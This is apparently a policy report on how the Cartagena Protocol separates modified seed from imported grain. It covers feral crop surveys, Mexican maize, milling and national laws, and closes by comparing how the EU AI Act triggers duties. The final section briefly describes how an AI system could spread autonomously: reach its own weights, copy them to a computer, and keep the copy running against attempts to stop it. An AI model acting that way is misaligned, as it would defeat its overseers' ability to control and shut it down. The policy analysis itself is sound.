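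A study around the port of Kashima followed individual patches, which is better evidence on persistence. For *Persistence of Feral Populations of Brassica napus Originated from Spilled Seeds*, researchers visited 19 sites every month from July 2004 to December 2005. Most patches depended on newly spilled seed, and only a few, on open ground, kept going for years on their own. ("Feral" here means descended from a crop but growing without cultivation.)

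Some plants along Route 23 tolerated both weedkillers, although no company sold oilseed rape with both traits. Sohn and colleagues suggest that two kinds of modified plant had crossed. The cross may have happened in Japan, which would mean escaped plants were reproducing there, or in a Canadian field before export, since both kinds grow in Canada.

The port researchers also tested plants from 1,169 groups of brown mustard and 184 groups of field mustard, two related species, and found none with the added genes, although another Japanese survey has reported a hybrid with field mustard. Neither relative is native to Japan, so a hybrid would not by itself count as harm to native biodiversity. The Japanese surveys show that spilled seed has germinated and formed a few lasting patches, with no sign so far that the plants have displaced native vegetation.

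### Switzerland, where nobody meant to import the crop

Switzerland bans the cultivation and import of modified oilseed rape, but the plants grow there too. According to *Gene Flow and Hybridization Potential Between GM/NGT Crops and Conventional Varieties* (2026), a literature review, Swiss researchers looked for them in 2011 and 2012 along railway lines to two oil mills and at unloading points in Basel's Rhine port.

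In *Unexpected Diversity of Feral Genetically Modified Oilseed Rape (Brassica napus L.)*, Schulze, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2014) report a closer search of the two worst-affected sites, the port and the St. Johann freight station in Basel, which they sampled about once a month from April to autumn 2013. Of 2,291 oilseed rape plants from the port, 106 tolerated glyphosate and 22 tolerated glufosinate. At the station, 64 of 279 plants tolerated glyphosate.

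Trains stopped carrying seed from the nearby silos through St. Johann in about 2009, so Schulze and colleagues think the modified plants there date from before then. If so, the plants had survived for about four years without new spills. The railway helped them by spraying the tracks with glyphosate, which killed competing plants. This is the clearest case of a lasting population in a country that does not grow the crop, though nobody counted the plants in 2009.

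The modified plants had also crossed with ordinary oilseed rape. Two of 48 samples of seed pods from unmodified plants contained the gene for glyphosate tolerance, and one of those plants stood 200 metres from the nearest known modified one. The researchers found no added genes in wild relatives. The most likely harm was extra hand weeding for the railway if the plants spread, because glyphosate was the only weedkiller that Switzerland allowed on railway tracks.

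The port companies told the researchers that they had imported no oilseed rape in 2012 or 2013, apart from a few hundred kilograms of crushed seed. The researchers suspected Canadian wheat, since Canadian farmers often grow cereals after oilseed rape. Later tests at two Swiss grain mills supported this, with oilseed rape making up about 0.005% of the wheat. Switzerland imported 247,000 tonnes of Canadian wheat from 2010 to 2012. If that share is by weight and was typical, the wheat contained about 12 tonnes of oilseed rape, or about five billion seeds.

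Article 7 of the Protocol could hardly have applied to these seeds. The wheat was not an LMO, and exporters declared no intended use for the oilseed rape because they did not mean to ship any.

### Maize, cotton and oilseed rape in South Korea

South Korea allows imports of several modified crops but does not allow farmers to grow them. *Monitoring the occurrence of genetically modified maize in Korea* (Han, Oh and colleagues, 2015) reports on searches of 31 sites around ports and feed mills each summer from 2010 to 2012. Surveyors found 11 modified maize plants in the first year, 35 in the second and five in the third. Most never reached the reproductive stage, and those found in 2010 and 2011 were not followed by new plants in the same spots.

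Modified maize appeared at the port of Gunsan in all three years of the survey, with one plant in the first, 28 in the second and one in the third. New spills explain this much better than surviving offspring do, because so few plants reproduced. The survey shows that grain spilled and germinated, and it is fairly good evidence against a lasting population at the sites it covered.

Modified cotton, which Korea imports partly as cattle feed, is more widespread. *Establishment and Application of a Monitoring Strategy for Living Modified Cotton* (2021) describes a nationwide survey of 3,921 sites between 2014 and 2018 that found 255 modified plants. About 62% of them grew along roads or near livestock farms. The authorities remove such plants when they find them, so the survey does not show how long the cotton would have lasted.

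Not all of these plants came from spilled feed. Numbers rose after someone grew unapproved cotton at an exhibition site in 2017. The Korean figures for oilseed rape also include plants that did not come from spilled grain. According to the US Department of Agriculture's *Agricultural Biotechnology Annual* (2017), Korean officials discovered that 32.4 tonnes of unapproved modified seed had entered undetected from China in 2016 and early 2017. They found the resulting plants in 56 regions.

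Nam, Han and colleagues (2024) report in *Evaluating the risk of living modified organisms on the natural ecosystem* that soybean and maize made up more than 98% of Korea's LMO imports from 2009 to 2023. But oilseed rape and cotton made up 85.4% of the modified plants that surveyors found outdoors. If the import share is by weight, surveyors found those two crops nearly 300 times as often per tonne imported as soybean and maize. Some of that gap comes from contaminated seed and planted displays, but probably not most of it.

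### Why some crops survive better than others

Seed size is part of the explanation. Based on the seed weights that Nam and colleagues measured, a tonne of oilseed rape contains about 78 times as many seeds as a tonne of maize. The small, round seeds also slip through gaps that would stop a maize kernel.

To compare survival, the researchers buried unmodified seeds of the four crops ten centimetres deep in a Korean field in December 2022 and dug up samples over 48 weeks. The table gives their main results. Each plot held only 20 seeds, so small differences mean little.

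| Crop | Seeds in a tonne | What happened to buried seed | Wild relatives in Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oilseed rape | About 420 million | Some germinated in the soil, up to eight weeks after burial | Brown mustard, widespread |
| Cotton | About 20 million | None germinated in the soil; almost none was viable after two weeks | Rarely present |
| Soybean | About 5.6 million | None germinated in the soil; some was viable after two weeks | Wild soybean, widespread |
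| Maize | About 5.4 million | None germinated in the soil; some was dormant after four weeks | Rarely present |

Oilseed rape seeds can become dormant after burial, staying alive for years without germinating until conditions change. *Feral genetically modified herbicide tolerant oilseed rape from seed import spills* (Devos, Hails and colleagues, 2011) reviews evidence that the seeds persist in fields for up to five years and sometimes ten or more. *Long-Term Monitoring of Field Trial Sites with Genetically Modified Oilseed Rape* reports that modified plants were still appearing at former trial sites in Germany after 15 years, though they had not spread. Maize has no comparable reserve of seed in the soil.

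The crops also differ in how they shed their seed. Ripe oilseed rape pods split open easily, and a field can lose up to a tenth of its yield this way. A maize plant holds its kernels on a cob inside a husk and depends on people to scatter them, which makes it much harder for maize to spread from a roadside.

An added gene can spread to wild relatives only if the crop lives long enough to flower near them. Soybean has a widespread wild relative in Korea, but field trials there have not detected the added gene moving into it. Korean researchers think a gene may already have moved from modified oilseed rape into brown mustard.

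Even for oilseed rape, most roadside patches in a ten-year British survey lasted between one and four years. Devos and colleagues argue that the presence of feral plants is not in itself an environmental problem. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) agrees that oilseed rape can sustain itself on disturbed ground but not in undisturbed habitats. Devos worked for EFSA, so these opinions are not wholly independent, but the biology supports them because tolerance of a weedkiller gives a plant no obvious advantage where nobody sprays.

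Feral populations may last longer than this suggests. Travers, Bishop and Sagers (2024), in *Persistence of genetically engineered canola populations in the U.S.*, repeated a 2010 roadside survey of North Dakota in 2021 and again found oilseed rape at more than 40% of sites. Almost all the state's crop is modified, but about 24% of the plants they tested were not, so some of these may descend from older feral plants or have lost the added gene. This evidence is indirect, and because nearby farms keep supplying new seed, it is a better guide to what happens after planting than after import.

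### Maize in Mexico

Maize hardly survives without people, but small farmers in Mexico regularly replant seed saved from their own harvest, swap it with neighbours and try out kernels from elsewhere. They also maintain many local varieties, known as landraces. Mexico stopped approving the planting of modified maize in 1998 but kept importing American grain, some of which reached village shops.

Ignacio Chapela and David Quist of the University of California, Berkeley, reported in *Nature* in November 2001 that modified DNA had entered local maize landraces in the Mexican state of Oaxaca. They used the polymerase chain reaction, which copies a chosen stretch of DNA until there is enough to detect, to look for a short sequence from a plant virus that engineers commonly use to switch on an added gene. They found it in four samples of local maize and in grain from a shop run by Diconsa, a government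 food agency, but not in maize from Peru or in Oaxacan seed from 1971.

They also made the bolder claim that the added DNA had landed in many different places in the maize genome, based on a variant of PCR that reads the DNA on either side of a known sequence. That would suggest the added DNA was breaking up and moving around as the plants bred.

Two groups of critics replied in *Nature* in April 2002, arguing that the method had picked up ordinary maize DNA by mistake and that the weak signals behind the first claim could have come from laboratory contamination. Quist and Chapela admitted misidentifying some sequences but stood by their main finding and offered results from a different test. The journal's editor concluded that the evidence was "not sufficient to justify the publication of the original paper", though *Nature* did not formally retract it. The criticism badly damaged the claim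 about scattered DNA but left open whether modified maize was growing in Oaxaca.

Ortiz-García and colleagues (2005) then reported a much larger survey in *Absence of detectable transgenes in local landraces of maize in Oaxaca, Mexico*. They detected no transgenes in 153,746 seeds from 870 plants in 125 fields, sampled in 2003 and 2004, and concluded that modified maize was absent or extremely rare in those fields.

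The number of seeds makes this result look stronger than it is. About 177 seeds came from each plant, and seeds from one cob share a mother, so they are not independent samples. Modified plants are also likely to cluster in the fields of farmers who planted imported grain. If 1% of the region's fields had contained modified plants, a random sample of 125 fields would have had about a 28% chance (0.99^125) of missing them all. The survey is good evidence that modified maize was not widespread in the area, but it could easily have missed a few affected fields.

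Piñeyro-Nelson, van Heerwaarden and colleagues (2009), in *Transgenes in Mexican maize*, did find modified sequences in three of 23 Oaxacan localities sampled in 2001, but in none of nine sampled in 2002. Two of the three positive localities tested positive again in 2004, so the genes had either persisted there or been reintroduced. Scientists from a commercial testing laboratory disputed these results as well.

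More recent work helps explain why the surveys disagree. Agapito-Tenfen, Lopez and colleagues (2017), in *Transgene flow in Mexican maize revisited*, blame the lack of a common method for testing landraces. They compared two communities that manage seed differently and found modified DNA in only one. *Local and Regional Dynamics of Native Maize Seed Lot Use* (2023) reports a survey of 906 small producers in three states and tests of maize for modified DNA. The presence of modified DNA was associated with selling seed in Oaxaca and with using farm machinery in Chiapas. These are correlations, but they are consistent with the genes spreading through seed that people handle.

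It is harder to show that the seed began as imported food. The Commission for Environmental Cooperation, which Canada, Mexico and the United States set up alongside their trade agreement, investigated after Oaxacan communities and environmental groups petitioned it. In its 2004 report, *Maize and Biodiversity*, the commission accepted that modified genes had entered some landraces, named American grain as the likely source, and noted that small farmers sometimes plant grain from Diconsa shops.

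In *Dispersal of Transgenes through Maize Seed Systems in Mexico*, Dyer and colleagues (2009) tested farmers' seed from across the country for two proteins that modified maize produces, and found one in 3.1% of samples and the other in 1.8%. Imported seed and grain could explain the pattern in west-central Mexico, but not in the southeast, where the proteins were most common. Migrants bringing seed home, or informal trade in improved varieties, may have contributed.

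The commission found no evidence that the added genes had reduced the diversity of landraces. It saw no reason to expect them to do more damage than other genes from modern varieties, which farmers have crossed with local maize for decades. But many of the people who had asked for the inquiry considered the genes' presence a harm in itself, and ecological surveys cannot settle that disagreement.

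There is good evidence that modified maize got into farmers' fields in Mexico, and reasonable evidence that imported grain was one route. It is uncertain whether the genes have persisted or keep arriving. The case still counts heavily against relying on a shipper's stated purpose, because farmers can sow grain that was shipped for another use. Sowing lets the maize grow in the environment, as seed dormancy and splitting pods do for oilseed rape.

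### Milling grain before people can plant it

*Maize and Biodiversity* recommended milling modified grain as soon as it entered Mexico. The US government objected that this would raise the price of maize for Mexican livestock farmers and consumers. But milled grain cannot grow, so there would be no need to predict whether buyers would plant it.

Coarse crushing for animal feed is less thorough and leaves some seed able to grow. In *Volunteer Plants' Occurrence and the Environmental Adaptability of Genetically Modified Fodder Corn*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2023) report spreading 75 kilograms of commercially crushed maize on a Korean field. It produced 28 plants in 2021 and 39 in 2022, and weeds outcompeted all of them. By comparison, about 98% of whole kernels of a Korean fodder variety germinated at 20°C in laboratory tests.

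Choi and colleagues report germination rates of 0.01% for 28 plants and 0.07% for 39, but both came from the same weight of maize, so the second rate should be only slightly higher. They also give the field's area as 750 square centimetres, which would put the maize more than a metre deep. These look like reporting errors, and on any plausible reading crushing prevented nearly all growth. The plants' deaths are less informative, since a farmer who wanted the plants would have weeded around them.

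Milling became a condition for food aid during the southern African food crisis of 2002, when the United States sent whole maize that included modified grain. Food aid is an especially hard case for a rule based on intended use, because families may have eaten their seed after a failed harvest, and the aid may be the only maize they have to plant.

Malawi, Mozambique and Zimbabwe agreed to take the maize if it was milled first. Zambia, where more than two million people needed food, refused modified maize altogether. President Levy Mwanawasa called it "poison", and the government kept to its decision after sending a group of scientists abroad to investigate. Zambia also turned down the offer of milled maize, although people often describe it as refusing only unmilled grain. Milling could have met the government's concerns about local varieties and exports to Europe, but not its doubt that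 the maize was safe to eat in the quantities that Zambians eat a staple food.

Milled maize spoils sooner than whole grain, so aid agencies and traders cannot store it for as long. A country also needs enough mills near the port or border, and any delay in milling matters far more in a famine than in the ordinary feed trade.

The location of the mill also matters. In Basel, most of the modified plants grew where ships unload, so grain can escape before it reaches even a mill inside the port. Milling at the port would help more in Mexico or Zambia, where the main worry is whole maize reaching villages. Milling in the exporting country would prevent both kinds of escape, but exporters would then ship flour, which many feed companies do not want.

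### How well intended use predicts what happens

An individual seed's intended use is an excellent predictor of whether it will end up in the environment. Japan imported about 2.35 million tonnes of oilseed rape in 2011, or roughly a thousand trillion seeds, and the port survey that spring found 189 groups of plants, one for every five trillion seeds. The surveyors searched only near ports, and a group could contain many plants, but even if they missed 99.9% of the groups, there would be only one for every five billion seeds. By contrast, nearly all of the seed that farmers buy to sow ends up in the environment.

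No survey has measured the share of imported seed that spills, because researchers count only the plants that grow from it. The share of imported maize that Mexican farmers sow is also unknown, and this matters more because maize grows much better in a farmer's field than at the edge of a dock.

Imported grain rarely escapes into the environment. When it does, whether it lasts depends more on the crop and the place than on the grain's intended use. Oilseed rape survived on a railway siding in Basel that was sprayed with herbicide, whereas maize at Korean feed mills died within the season. Where farmers save seed, the same maize could last for as long as they choose to replant it.

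There is less evidence on harm than on escape. In *Assessment of genetically modified maize MON 87403 for food and feed uses* (2018), EFSA expected only occasional feral plants from spilled grain and saw no safety concern. This is a reasonable prediction for Europe rather than a measurement. EFSA's *Assessment of genetically modified soybean FG72 for renewal authorisation* (2026) describes nine years of monitoring reports that relied on searches of published research and on importers and processors to record any harm they noticed, though they would be unlikely to notice a slow change in roadside plants.

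Most of the feral oilseed rape studied carries tolerance to a weedkiller, which helps a plant only where that weedkiller is sprayed. Genes for surviving drought or resisting insects could also help it on unsprayed ground, so the lack of harm from present varieties is only limited evidence that varieties with those genes would be harmless. The port surveys also come from rich countries where most grain goes straight to industrial mills. Mexico's experience is more relevant to countries where people buy whole maize at a market and keep some for planting.

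## How importing countries apply the two procedures

Many of the largest buyers of grain, including China, the European Union, Japan and Mexico, require approval before a modified crop can enter as food or feed, as Article 11(4) allows. The lighter procedure is therefore least demanding in countries that have not passed such laws.

### Decisions on the Clearing-House

Parties report every few years on how they apply the Protocol. The CBD Secretariat's *Review of consistency of information between the fourth national reports* (2024) compares the fourth round of reports with what governments had posted on the Biosafety Clearing-House. It covers the 145 Parties that had submitted their fourth reports by 6 March 2024. The reports were due in 2019, so its figures mostly describe the second half of the 2010s.

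| | Approvals of imports for release (AIA) | Decisions on commodity LMOs (Article 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Parties reporting at least one | 21 | 33, counting the EU as one |
| Had published none | 18 | 19 |
| Had published fewer than they reported | 2 | 2 |
| Had published a matching number | 1 | 11 |
| Had published more than they reported | 0 | 1 |

More Parties had taken decisions on commodities than had approved imports for release. Vietnam had certified 31 modified plants for food and feed but only five, all maize, for release. China had approved 52 modifications in crops, all for processing only. Governments had made many decisions on commodities, although Article 11 does not oblige an importing country to make any.

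Some of the missing decisions may be on the Clearing-House under the wrong heading, where an official searching for them may not find them. At least one Party had filed its decisions on limited releases as "any other decisions". The form for commodities did not require governments to distinguish decisions on domestic use from decisions on imports, though the Secretariat has since corrected this.

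An unpublished decision matters more for grain than for seed, because publication is the only warning other governments receive under Article 11. Under advance informed agreement (AIA), the importing country also sends its decision to the notifier, so the company learns the result either way. Paraguay and Uruguay, which both export modified soybeans, reported commodity decisions but had published none. Brazil, the largest grower of modified crops among the Parties, is not among the 33.

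The Secretariat looked for missing notices but did not measure how many of those it found met the fifteen-day limit. In October 2024 the Parties urged one another to publish import and release decisions "in a timely manner", according to the CBD's text of the decision.

There is also no regular count of Article 11(6) declarations, which let developing countries without a relevant law decide on a modified organism before its first import. The indicators for the CBD's *Fifth assessment and review of the effectiveness of the Cartagena Protocol* track laws, staff and risk assessments, but none counts these declarations separately, so they will not show how many of the countries that Article 11(6) was written for use it.

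### Approval before the first cargo

In the European Union, a company needs approval to sell modified maize for food or feed even if it does not apply to grow the maize there. The European Food Safety Authority assesses one modification at a time, and a cross that combines two approved modifications normally needs its own approval. The company must assess what would happen if viable grain spilled during transport and must propose a monitoring plan. Member states then vote, but they seldom reach the required majority for or against, so the European Commission usually approves the import itself, for ten years.

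The EU requires prior approval both to import modified crops and to grow them. It has approved dozens for import but only one for cultivation, an insect-resistant maize called MON 810, which more than half of the member states have barred from their own fields. European livestock farmers depend on imported soybeans, which gives governments a strong reason to allow those imports, and there is no comparable pressure to allow planting.

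The EU has also partly addressed the exporters' complaint about mixed cargoes. Since 2011 it has tolerated up to 0.1% of an unapproved variety in feed, if another country has approved the variety and an EU application is under way. There is no such tolerance for food. The limit for feed is too low to solve the problem. If one farm in a hundred grew a new variety, that variety would make up about 1% of a mixed cargo on average, ten times the limit.

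The EU regulation that implements the Protocol requires European exporters to comply with an importing country's decision on commodity LMOs, even if that country is not a Party. If a developing country has made a declaration under Article 11(6), exporters must wait for the procedure to finish. They also may not export a commodity LMO unless the EU has authorised it or the importing country has expressly agreed. This gives little protection to countries without a biosafety law, because the EU grows very little modified grain and is not a large exporter of it.

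Japan's law, in force since 2004, distinguishes contained use from all other use, rather than seed from grain. Unloading viable grain at a port therefore falls in the same category as sowing a field, and a developer must submit an assessment of the effects on biodiversity before its maize can enter as feed. Many Japanese approvals cover cultivation as well as import, but farmers do not grow modified food or feed crops commercially, mainly because of reluctance among farmers and shoppers. South Korea has also required approval for commodity imports since 2008, but modified crops are not grown commercially there because the government has not approved them for cultivation.

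China's procedure for grain can be as demanding as AIA. A foreign developer that wants to sell a modified crop for processing needs a safety certificate, and the authorities have 270 days to decide, as under AIA. China has long required approval in the exporting country first, and it also runs its own tests. If the exporting country approved the caterpillar-resistant maize on 1 March 2027 and the company applied to China the same day, a decision that took the full 270 days would come on 26 November, after the first northern harvest, even if tests caused no delay. The long wait for Viptera maize arose under similar rules.

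### Peru's moratorium and the African model law

Peru distinguishes between LMOs for planting and LMOs for eating more clearly than most countries do. A 2011 law imposed a ten-year moratorium on importing or producing LMOs for cultivation or breeding, and in 2021 Congress extended it to the end of 2035. The law exempts LMOs for food, feed and processing, as well as those for contained research and medicines. Peru buys much of its poultry feed from Argentina and the United States, where most maize is modified, so the exemption covers a large trade.

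Peruvian farmers also keep many traditional varieties of maize, and an imported kernel could sprout in their fields as it could in Oaxaca. Peru's rule has one advantage over Article 7, because it covers production inside the country as well as shipments. Anyone who sows imported modified feed therefore breaks the law, even if the importer declared the grain honestly. Inspectors still have to find the plants, and a smallholder may not know that the maize is modified.

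The African Union's model law on biotechnology, by contrast, requires written approval before anyone imports, releases or sells a modified organism, whether for planting, food, feed or processing. Tewolde Egziabher, the Like-Minded Group's lead negotiator, helped draft it in the years around the Protocol's adoption. The law also covers products made from modified organisms, so flour would need approval as well as whole grain. African governments could therefore adopt at home roughly the rules for grain that they had failed to get in Montreal, and go further.

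The model is not binding, and a strict law does not necessarily keep modified crops out. Ethiopia's 2009 law was close to the model, but the government relaxed it in 2015. Ethiopia later reported to the CBD Secretariat that it had approved insect-resistant cotton for commercial use and issued a special permit for insect-resistant maize. Requiring consent for everything also puts a heavy load on a small authority, which has to spend some of its time reviewing products that cannot grow, such as flour.

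### Mexico's decrees and the trade panel

Mexico, where maize originated, is one of the biggest buyers of American maize, more than 90% of which is modified. Under its 2005 biosafety law, one set of officials issues permits for release into the environment, and the health regulator authorises food uses. During the period covered by its fourth national report, Mexico granted 86 release permits for all crops (29 experimental, 44 pilot and 13 commercial) and 46 authorisations for commodities.

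Mexico began to allow trial plots of modified maize in 2009, but a court suspended planting permits in 2013 after farmers, scientists and campaigners sued. The country continued to import maize grain from the United States.

On 31 December 2020, President Andrés Manuel López Obrador issued a decree that covered more than planting. It ordered officials to stop authorising modified maize for the Mexican diet and to replace it by the end of January 2024. American exporters could not tell whether "diet" included feed for the chickens and pigs that eat most of their maize. A second decree, on 13 February 2023, banned modified maize for dough and tortillas at once and ordered officials to replace it gradually in animal feed and other processed food, without a fixed deadline.

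The tortilla ban was also based on intended use, but it divided uses more finely than the Protocol does. The same maize could legally be fed to pigs but not made into tortilla dough. The ban probably had little immediate effect on trade, because Mexico grows most of the white maize used in tortillas and imports mainly yellow maize for livestock. The instruction on feed was a greater threat to exporters.

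The United States took the dispute to a panel under the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA) in August 2023, and Canada took part as a third party. Mexico argued that Mexicans eat far more maize than most people, often with little processing, so safety studies based on other diets might not apply. It also pointed to residues of the weedkiller glyphosate and to the risk that imported grain would cross with native maize. The United States replied that Mexico had not carried out a proper risk assessment and that Mexican regulators had already authorised many of the modified varieties.

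On 20 December 2024 the panel upheld all seven American claims. It found that Mexico had not based the tortilla ban or the phase-out on international standards or an adequate risk assessment, and that both restricted trade more than necessary. It also rejected Mexico's defences, which relied on public morals, conservation and the rights of indigenous peoples. The panel accepted that Mexico's concerns were genuine, but suggested that the government pursue them through a new risk assessment.

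Mexico's point about diet deserved an answer, since people who get much of their calories from one food are more exposed to anything harmful in it. But that is a reason to assess the risk, and the government imposed the ban before doing so. The environmental argument was a poor fit for the ban, because the 2023 decree still allowed imports of whole feed maize, which farmers can sow as easily as maize meant for tortillas. Milling the grain, as the Commission for Environmental Cooperation had recommended, would have done more to protect native maize.

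The Protocol gave Mexico little help because the United States is not a Party and the panel's task was to apply the USMCA. The two treaties also have different requirements. Article 11(4) of the Protocol requires only that a national decision on commodities be consistent with the Protocol's objective. It does not expressly call for a risk assessment, whereas the USMCA does. A government can therefore refuse grain without clearly breaching the Protocol and still lose a trade case over the refusal.

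Mexico withdrew the tortilla ban and the phase-out in February 2025. The following month, under President Claudia Sheinbaum, it amended its constitution. Article 4 now requires maize grown in Mexico to be free of genetic modifications made with techniques that overcome natural barriers to reproduction or recombination. This wording is very close to the Protocol's definition of modern biotechnology. Every other use of modified maize must be evaluated under the law to protect biosafety, health and the country's "biocultural" heritage.

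After four years of argument, Mexico returned to separating planting from other uses, but its constitution forbids planting outright, whereas AIA would only require consent. Under the amendment, a future government could still make the evaluation of grain imports so strict that it worked as a ban, which would risk another trade case. *Mexico Says USMCA Trade Pact Lasts 10 Years* (The Rio Times, 2026) reports that the USMCA will run for ten more years, with annual reviews, after the United States declined to renew it for sixteen. American negotiators could raise maize again at each review.

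So far imports have grown. El Economista's *México batirá récord de importaciones de maíz en 2026 y 2027* (2026) reported in June that the US Department of Agriculture expected record Mexican maize imports in 2026 and 2027. A consultancy cited in El Economista's *México aumenta importaciones de maíz tras disminución en superficie de cosecha* (2026) estimates that Mexico will produce about 23.5 million tonnes in 2026 and use 48.2 million. The gap of 24.7 million tonnes is about 82 trillion kernels, at 0.3 grams each. The amendment does not require anyone to mill these kernels, so whether the ban on planting holds depends on what buyers do with them.

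The planting ban seems to have cost the seed industry little. Bayer, which sells modified maize in other countries, said the ban had not hurt it because its Mexican research had concentrated on conventional hybrids (Malacara, 2026, *La prohibición del maíz transgénico no frenó a Bayer en México*). This is to be expected, because no company had been able to sell modified maize seed to Mexican farmers for more than a decade.

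### Where the line survives

| | Planting | Food, feed and processing |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Approval needed; one maize allowed | Approval needed; dozens of crops allowed |
| Japan | Approval needed; often granted but not used | Approval needed under the same law |
| China | Separate approval needed | Approval needed, after approval in the exporting country |
| Peru | Moratorium until the end of 2035 | Exempt from the moratorium |
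| African Union model law | Approval needed | Approval needed, including for products such as flour |
| Mexico since 2025 | Constitutional ban for maize | Evaluation and authorisation |
| A Party with no law or declaration | AIA still applies to imports from other Parties | No consent needed under Article 11 |

Requiring prior approval for grain has not stopped the grain trade, which is some evidence against the exporters' prediction of prohibitive delay. The evidence is limited because China, Japan and the EU have experienced regulators and markets valuable enough that seed companies will readily pay to apply. A company might not bother to apply in a small country that buys a few shiploads a year. If that country required approval for every variety, it could lose access to ordinary mixed cargoes and have to pay more for separated grain.

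Countries that require approval for both planting and eating modified crops have also kept the two separate. The EU and South Korea allow imports of grain that their farmers may not plant, and Peru and Mexico have written much the same policy into law. Not all of these governments think the grain is harmless, but they need feed and have found it politically much easier to ban growing a crop than to stop importing it.

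### Countries that cannot act on a notice

The Protocol obliges every Party to take the legal and administrative measures needed to implement it, but some have never done so. The *Report of the Compliance Committee under the Cartagena Protocol* (June 2026) lists 26 Parties, about 15% of the membership, under individual review for this reason. Eighteen of them, including Botswana, Lebanon, Morocco, Trinidad and Tobago, Tunisia and Yemen, had submitted plans to put the missing measures in place. The other eight had not submitted the plans the Committee asked for, and six of those had not responded to repeated requests.

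A few of the 26 have made progress. Kyrgyzstan reported adopting a biosafety law, while the Gambia and Somalia reported partial measures. But the Committee saw "only limited progress" overall, despite its own efforts and some funding. Reporting, which doesn't require a parliament to pass a law, has improved much more. By the June meeting, 135 Parties, or 78%, had submitted their fifth national reports.

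A shortage of officials is only part of the explanation. Almost all Parties have permanent biosafety staff, according to the Parties' decision on the previous review, published by the CBD. The Committee observed that technical staff can help draft a law but cannot control whether their government adopts it. In a country without such a law, an official may read the notice about the caterpillar-resistant maize and understand the risk assessment but have no legal power to stop a shipment.

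The Parties took up compliance again in Yerevan in October 2026. EconoTimes' *COP17 Plenary Adopts 14 Decisions as Cali Fund Talks Continue* (2026) reports that they adopted eight decisions under the Protocol on 23 October, and that the subjects of that day's decisions included compliance and reporting. The Committee had recommended that the meeting urge governments to speed up their biosafety laws and remind them to publish the laws they had. It also wanted the Global Environment Facility, which finances work under the Convention, to offer money specifically for this purpose. It did not recommend any change to the Article 11 procedure, such as a temporary bar on grain for countries still without a law.

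Having a law does not always ensure that imports are assessed either. Indonesia assesses modified crops for environmental, food and feed safety, and it imports maize and soybeans from the United States and Argentina. According to its fourth national report, exporters mix modified and ordinary crops to keep the price down, and the cargoes arrive without being labelled as modified. Importers do not apply for assessments because they consider the goods unmodified. Indonesian officials evidently know that the cargoes contain modified crops, but an assessment starts only when someone applies for one.

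Governments also learn little from one another about organisms that cross a border by accident. In the fourth reports, 15 Parties said they had become aware of an unintentional movement of LMOs into their territory. When the CBD Secretariat checked the Clearing-House in 2024, it found no notifications of such movements, so a country relying on it for warnings would have received none. The treaty requires notification only when significant harm is likely, and some incidents may not have met that threshold. One Party gave this explanation for modified petunias and aquarium fish.

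Zimbabwe uses a method that depends less on notices and paperwork. When food or feed runs short, it imports grain from countries that grow modified crops, and inspectors from its National Biotechnology Authority supervise the milling. They need only make sure that no whole grain spills on the way to the mill and that all of it is ground, and do not have to identify each variety in the cargo.

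## What triggers duties in current AI rules

The main AI laws in Europe and the United States set most duties by how much computing power a developer used to train a model, whether the developer has supplied the model to anyone else, and, in some cases, what the product is for. No AI law has a distinction like the Protocol's between seed and grain. A comparison with the Protocol depends more on four other properties: how many people use a system, whether its developer has published its parameters (weights), whether it acts without a person approving each step, and whether it can spread on its own.

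### Four properties that vary separately

A system can have one of these properties and lack most of the others, as four invented examples show.

| System | Many users? | Published weights? | Acts without step-by-step approval? | Can spread autonomously? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot that answers questions for 100 million people | Yes | No | No | No |
| A translation model that a university posts online and 40 people download | No | Yes | No | No |
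| A program that pays one firm's invoices overnight | No | No | Yes | No |
| A laboratory prototype that can copy itself to other computers and keep running | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The separation has one limit, because a system that spreads autonomously is by definition acting without step-by-step approval. Any system that can spread can therefore also act alone, which rules out four of the 16 possible combinations.

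Some of these properties are also easier to check than others. Anyone can see whether a model's weights are on the internet, and a company knows roughly how many customers it has. Whether a system acts without approval is harder to check because it may depend on a setting. An agent, an AI system that carries out a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser, might ask its user to approve every purchase one day and none the next.

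The ability to spread is the hardest to establish, because it depends on the system's surroundings as well as the model. The system has to reach a copy of its own weights, get them onto a suitable computer, and keep the new copy running when somebody tries to stop it. Open-weight release makes the weights easy to reach but does not supply the computer. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and needs eight of Nvidia's H200 chips to hold it in memory, though small models run on a laptop.

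### The EU AI Act

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) has separate rules for AI systems with particular high-risk uses and for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Recital 97 of its preamble distinguishes systems from models to provide legal certainty.

For high-risk systems, the trigger is usually the intended purpose, which the European Commission's *Article 3* defines as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", as described in the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents. For example, software for ranking job applicants is high-risk, while similar software for ranking holiday photographs is not. The provider must have a high-risk system assessed before putting it on the market, and for most uses it does the assessment itself.

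The EU AI Act's high-risk rules depend on intended use, much as Article 7 of the Protocol does, but they usefully require the provider to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well. This means use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. Article 7 does not require a grain exporter to consider that a smallholder might sow maize sold as feed. The high-risk rules are not yet fully in force. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus, moved the date for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*.

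A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, so the Act uses a different trigger. Duties begin when a provider places the model on the market, that is, first makes it available in the EU. "Making available" covers supply for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Recital 97 mentions online access and direct download as ways of placing a model on the market, so the trigger covers both a company that runs a model as a service and one that publishes the weights.

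Providers' basic duties are to write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, and publish a summary of the training data. Releasing the model's weights openly under a free licence removes some of these duties, on the reasoning that anyone can already inspect what the developer has published. The rules reduce the basic duties in this way even though the developer cannot undo the release.

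The relief ends if the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The provider must then notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model, assess and reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. It does not need the Commission's permission to release the model.

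The Commission can also decide to place a model in this class, based partly on how many users it has. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The criteria also include the number of other registered users and the model's level of autonomy. There is no separate rule for autonomy, though, and the Commission advises that AI agents are not a separate category and that the existing definitions cover them.

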